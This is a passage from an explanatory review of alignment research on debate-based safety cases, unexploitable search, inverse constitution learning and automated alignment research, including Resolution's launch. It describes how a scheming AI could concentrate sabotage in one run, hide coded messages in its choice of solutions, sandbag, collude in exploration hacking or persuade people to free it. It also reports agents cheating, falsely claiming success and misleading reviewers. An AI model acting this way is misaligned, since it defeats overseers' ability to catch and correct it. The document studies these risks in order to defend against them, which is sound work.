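Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument of the same kind. If all 100 steps are true and he gives each a probability of 0.99, he is off by only 0.01 on each step, which is hard for Alice to exploit, yet the probability of the conclusion still falls to 0.37. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the overall answer. An argument with several independent lines of support is more likely to be stable than one long chain. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), shortly after the sketch appeared. They show that, under stability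 assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Alice must also know how to answer the claims correctly.

Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that real research questions are stable, and left that part of their diagram blank. When a question is unstable, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. Even when a question is stable, a debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another, and each subclaim would look fine to a judge who saw it alone. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which can catch this. Some true claims are also hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail.

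Human judges also make errors. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but shared biases will not, and the debaters will learn to exploit them. The AI model that simulates the judge might also misrepresent what people think. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though judges who do well there may do badly on other subjects. The four expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

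Another commenter feared that debaters would push judges towards unfamiliar questions, where people depend on slow and unreliable philosophical reasoning. Irving replied that physicists knew where Newton's theory had been tested, and saw signs of its limits, long before they had relativity. A debate might similarly show that a question lies beyond the range of trusted methods, and end without an answer. Irving accepted that this would limit what people could get from the system. The approach would also fail if people were in a competition they could win only with the withheld answer.

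### Training that continues in use

A system that is honest in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks have changed or because it was only pretending to be honest. The proposed remedy is online training, in which debaters argue over every action the agent takes, such as whether it is the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the results.

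This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. Christiano had made the idea precise in 2021. With a perfect training objective, the total value of the system's work falls short of an aligned system's by at most

O(ρk√T).

Here ρ is the most value any single decision can lose, k is the delay before retraining, in steps, and T is the total number of steps. The O means that the shortfall is at most a fixed multiple of the expression when T is large. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per step shrinks over time, halving each time T quadruples.

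Debate does not provide a perfect objective, however. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for this:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where ε′ is the share of answers that are wrong at equilibrium. The added term grows in direct proportion to the number of steps, so no amount of retraining removes it. The only ways to keep it small are to make errors rarer or to make each one less harmful. The AI Security Institute also warns that online training works only on average, and that any single output could still be dishonest.

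### How many errors the setting can take

Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as if a highly competent adversary had chosen each one. They argue that effective sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent cannot commit that many in one run. They consider the second claim straightforward to support with a calculation from the error rate, the number of actions and Z.

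The result depends heavily on how the errors are spread. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run, 1 per cent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 10 bad ones. An average run contains two. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a given run is about 1 in 25,000. But a scheming system could behave perfectly in four runs and take 10 bad actions in the fifth. Its error rate would still be 1 per cent, and it would sabotage

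200 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.2

of its runs, or one in five.

The four share this worry and describe a system that errs only where the judges cannot catch it, so that its few errors form a coordinated plan. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs but does not stop a system from concentrating its errors in one. The system would not need to remember earlier runs, since it could misbehave only when a question touched on a certain subject. A developer would therefore need to limit the errors in any single run as well as keep the average low. Debate could also miss statements that are true but misleading, a problem that Pfau and others took up in their work on unexploitable search.

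A commenter also doubted that containment would work, and expected the debaters or the simulated judge to persuade someone to let them out. A co-author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the sketch's weakest part, and said the team had spent less time on it because they hoped to move on to high-stakes settings. The co-author was more optimistic that other safeguards could contain such a system for a while, with debate catching the subtler sabotage.

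### Experiments on debate

Early experiments on debate gave encouraging but limited results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about stories that only the human experts helping them could read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it, while weaker AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent without it.

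In both studies the debaters had read the text and the judge had not. Debate therefore helped the judge learn information only the debaters had, which is easier than helping a judge assess reasoning beyond their ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Training debaters has had a modest effect so far. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates against itself, and its judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate.

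Newer work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They measured how AI models of different strengths performed in four oversight games, then estimated how often weaker overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used in chess. In an ordinary contest, a player that far behind wins about one game in eleven. The estimate for debate was 51.7 per cent, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the other games, so oversight by debate would still fail almost half the time.

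These experiments leave most of the sketch untested. Buhl and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used one set of reading questions and simple debates with few levels. They list as open questions whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, whether instability is a real problem, and whether obfuscated arguments appear as theory predicts. Irving has since said that later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from the results is not reassuring.

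### Is this the right kind of argument?

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. Others question the whole approach.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In aviation, engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI tend to concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier template, which Buhl, Hilton and Irving had helped to write, for resting a claim directly on evidence without an argument to connect them. They warn that a badly done safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision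 someone has already made.

They criticize the field as a whole, and their criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch. The sketch relies mainly on evidence about how training works, and it continues that training while the model is in use. They also include debate as possible evidence in their example of a safety case. But a full safety case would also have to cover the model's first stage of training, which the sketch assumes is already complete, and how the company is run, which the sketch barely covers.

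A more pessimistic objection is that no method within reach will be good enough. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a 90-minute debate held that August between Irving, by then chief scientist at Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that aligning superintelligent systems was more or less beyond current human institutions, or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. The sketch cannot settle this, because it deals with a system only slightly better than people, in a setting where mistakes are tolerable. When the stakes are high, two of its four claims fail, because a single error could be disastrous and retraining would come too late.

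Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by generating many candidate actions and training on them before the system carries any out. They also argue that early systems could do valuable alignment research under low-stakes conditions, and so help make their more dangerous successors safe. That plan requires more than honesty because, as the AI Security Institute notes in its agenda, an AI researcher could be honest but wrong.

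## Errors that debate can miss, and the risks of automating alignment research

Debate rewards correct answers, but many tasks have more than one correct answer. A system with a hidden aim could always answer correctly while choosing the answers that serve that aim, for example by writing code that is easier to break into later. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. It arises even in the low-stakes settings that the safety case assumes, because a long series of harmless-looking choices can together carry out a plan.

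The system's hidden aim might be to maximise a secret reward alongside the visible one, or to leave coded messages for later use. If a task has four equally good solutions, the choice between them can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a thousand such tasks could hold a message of 250 characters. A random choice carries no message, but it is difficult to make a system choose randomly among good solutions without lowering the quality of its work.

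### A game that forces variety

One known approach adds a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the reward. At the optimum, the system would pick each solution in proportion to its reward, so a hidden aim could not affect its choices. But Hilton and colleagues expect that optimum to be unreachable in most cases, and a system that falls short of it can earn the bonus in useless ways. For example, it could randomize the variable names in its code and still put the same weakness in every program.

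Another method, from theoretical computer science, is to pick a random hash function, which turns any text into a string of k bits, and accept only solutions whose hash is all zeros. About one solution in 2ᵏ passes, so a system can rarely submit the solution it would otherwise have chosen. When k is 10, finding a solution that passes takes about a thousand attempts. But code has so many optional details, such as spacing and comments, that k might have to be in the thousands, and no efficient procedure can then find a solution that passes.

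Hilton and colleagues instead propose a game, an idea they credit to David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI. In the game, Alice is the system doing the task and Bob is an opponent.

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, which is a rule that labels each possible output either acceptable or "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule accepts her output, Alice wins.
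4. If the rule rejects it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that the rule accepts and that scores about as well on the task.

Despite its name, the "evil" label need not have anything to do with harm. The last condition stops Bob from winning by rejecting everything.

Suppose a task has four good solutions. Bob does best to accept one and reject the other three, since he can then always produce the accepted one himself. If Alice picks each solution a quarter of the time, she wins at least a quarter of the time whatever Bob does. If she has a favourite, she must use some other solution less than a quarter of the time, and Bob can hold her below that win rate by accepting only that solution. Bob also has to be unpredictable, because otherwise Alice could learn which solution he tends to accept. The post's notation leaves it unclear whether Bob accepts or rejects the solution he singles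 out, but its proof sketch works only if he accepts it, because Alice would win three times in four if he rejected just one.

Hilton and colleagues aim only to make at least half of Alice's outputs harmless. They assume that near every harmful solution there is a harmless one that scores about as well, such as the same program without its security hole. If two of the four solutions are harmless, choosing uniformly among all four meets the goal. But the argument also needs each harmful solution to have its own harmless counterpart. If three of the four were sabotaged versions of a single clean program, three quarters of Alice's outputs would be harmful. The post doesn't define "near" and says that a fuller analysis would have to.

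The game mainly makes it hard for a system to coordinate harm across tasks, though the system still does harm half the time. If a plan needed the harmful choice in ten tasks in a row, and each choice were an independent coin toss, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The game gives little protection against a plan that needs only one bad output.

The proof also assumes unlimited computing power. With that, the game leads to the same uniform choice as the entropy bonus, which Hilton and colleagues had already called impractical to reach. They hope the game will do better when computation is limited, because Bob can use short prompts as his rules. A prompt p rejects output y on task x if

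P(y | x, p) < P(y | x),

that is, if adding the prompt makes a language model less likely to write y. A prompt might ask for a solution that draws on a particular paper. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob would ignore that kind of variety. If short prompts can describe everything that matters for safety, training might converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus. But it is not clear to Hilton and colleagues whether the game copes well with limited computation and data. They also warn that if Bob and Alice share a hidden aim, they might collude in exploration hacking.

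### Objections to the game

The post's main example is an AI adviser that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because advice that pointed out the problem would score higher if people could recognise it. One of the authors replied that a model may still easily find a harmful solution whose flaw nobody can explain to a person, or may spread its preparations over many steps that no reviewer sees together. The commenter accepted that such cases could exist but still thought the example was bad, which seems right.

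A more damaging objection is that if Bob can use a rule that detects harm, he can also use its opposite, which accepts only harmful outputs. He would then have a reason to use the reversed rule against an Alice who was always harmless, which would push her towards doing harm about half the time. The author first answered that most good solutions are harmless, so an Alice who chose evenly among them would nearly always be harmless. The commenter pointed out that this relies on the full optimum that short prompts were meant to avoid. The author then agreed that restricting the rules makes a significant difference, and doubted that the game could keep the total probability of harm low for something like hidden weaknesses in code. The author still thought the game could make Alice's solutions more varied and keep her from serving the same hidden aim each time.

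The same commenter preferred to keep the AI close to human behaviour. People would take over some of its tasks partway through, and a second model would learn to imitate how they continued. Training would then penalise the AI by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/h(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the AI takes action a, h(a) is the imitator's probability, and the sum runs over all actions. The penalty is zero when the two agree. If there are two possible actions, and people take one of them once in a thousand times while the AI takes it half the time, the penalty is about 2.8 using natural logarithms. This discourages strange actions directly, whereas Bob's rules only encourage variety. The author replied that the method needs a steady supply of human work and holds the AI back once it becomes more capable than people. If capable people were cheaply available, the author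 could imagine preferring it.

One author also described a test that would be convincing. Researchers would train a model to imitate code containing security holes and then train it on the game. The game would count as useful if the rate of security holes fell back to normal after a number of steps proportional to the number of bad examples. The post promised a testing protocol and data sets soon. No post listed on Pfau's forum page between then and June 2026 has a title reporting such a result.

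### Looking for the aim itself

If researchers can't easily stop a hidden aim from influencing a system's choices, they might try to find out what that aim is. In April 2026, Pfau co-wrote a proposal for doing so, *From personas to intentions*. It starts from the idea that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects one of them. Anthropic compares such a model to an author who must work out the psychology of the people in a story. The proposal is to investigate what lies beneath the chosen character, because behaviour alone may not reveal what a model is pursuing, as the CoinRun agent showed.

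The main suggestion is inverse constitution learning. AI companies write constitutions, documents that set out a model's values and which of them take priority. Researchers would do the reverse and infer the priorities a model actually has from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity. They might find, for example, that avoiding harm overrides helpfulness, and then predict where one gives way to the other. To tell rival accounts of those priorities apart, they would need experiments in which each account predicts different behaviour.

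Words might not fully capture the result, just as they never quite capture an author's style. One commenter, whose group investigates the motives behind models' misbehaviour, warned that maps of a model's motives easily become messy, and so preferred narrower questions about particular incidents. The post reports no experiments of its own and notes that models of AI priorities do not yet use evidence from inside the network.

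### Mistakes without a hidden aim

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (2026) argue that AI systems that do alignment research could mislead people even without a hidden aim. Pfau had earlier co-written *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (March 2025), a case study of interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a neural network.

The 2026 paper examines a popular plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Developers begin with an agent that they have good reason to think is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 helps people study Agent 1, which then helps them study Agent 2, and so on. At each stage the research must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

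P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, and it joins the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues consider the possibility that this research looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside cases where an agent sabotages the work, or where nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it.

They think this could happen because much alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also a fuzzy task, but it is much easier to supervise than deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. Developers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous system by putting it in charge of something important, so they must rely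 on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Other sciences have also made long-lasting errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and later experiments and theory corrected them, but in alignment the first sign of a mistaken assessment might be a disaster.

Combining the evidence is a further difficulty. As an invented example, suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of clearing a model that is in fact scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is

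0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that every study would clear the model if it were. Each study can still have a 20 per cent chance of error overall, but the chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 5 per cent. Each study can be right about its own uncertainty while the combined assessment is badly overconfident.

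Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They may come to rely on concepts that people cannot follow. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The volume of AI research also makes these shared errors harder to trace.

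These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. It cites company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples, but testers caught those errors. The paper suggests a more direct experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

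Debate does not yet solve the problem, because experts will still disagree about some of the subclaims it produces. Bowkis and colleagues also say that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily combine probabilities that depend on one another. For instance, the earlier calculation in which Bob gave 100 steps a probability of 0.99 each multiplied them as if they were independent. Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests do not measure honesty well, neither will an agent that has learned to predict them. Another suggestion is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

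### Anthropic's automated researchers

Later in 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose and test training methods, and share their results. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 was perfect, would score 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

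The top method for each problem beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

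In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment resembles one step of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one.

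But it tests only the part of the plan where success is easy to measure. People had chosen the problems and checked the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to decide what would count as evidence of alignment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Bowkis and colleagues, and say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Claude models served as the agents, the monitor that checked their code, and the auditor and judge in the later safety tests, so the checks could miss the same errors as the agents.

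All ten reported methods also reduced the ability to follow instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed the check for lost abilities because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

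### Resolution's bet on automation

On 10 June 2026, less than a month after the paper by Bowkis and colleagues came out, Pfau and Irving helped launch a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, that is investing heavily in automated alignment research. Its research directors report to Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. Pfau is one of the founders who came from AISI's alignment team. Others came from Timaeus, which studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The founders planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

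They want stronger reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. They think no single line of research is very likely to provide those reasons, so they plan to pursue several at once and use each to fill gaps in the others. For example, learning theory might help with the convergence problem that Buhl and colleagues left open, by showing which equilibria training reaches.

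The founders give two reasons for betting on automation now. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, making automated experiments practical, and AI models had begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. The founders also believe that theory makes automated research easier to check, because a proof and an experiment can each expose errors that the other misses. A proof is also much easier to verify than an interpretation of an experiment.

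This answers only part of the worry about fuzzy tasks. A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong definition of safety, or rest on assumptions that real networks do not meet. The founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that their theories will be simplified, and that current models lack the research judgement of the best researchers. Citing the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, they say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming. They plan to rely on human researchers for judgement, have models from different companies check one another's work, and study how automation could fail while trying to make it succeed.

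Resolution later announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The money will pay for researchers and computing but not for training large models. A small part will go to alignment research elsewhere. The founders also consider evidence that alignment is hard a useful result. They said they stayed outside the AI companies partly because it would be easier to speak out if they found only obstacles.
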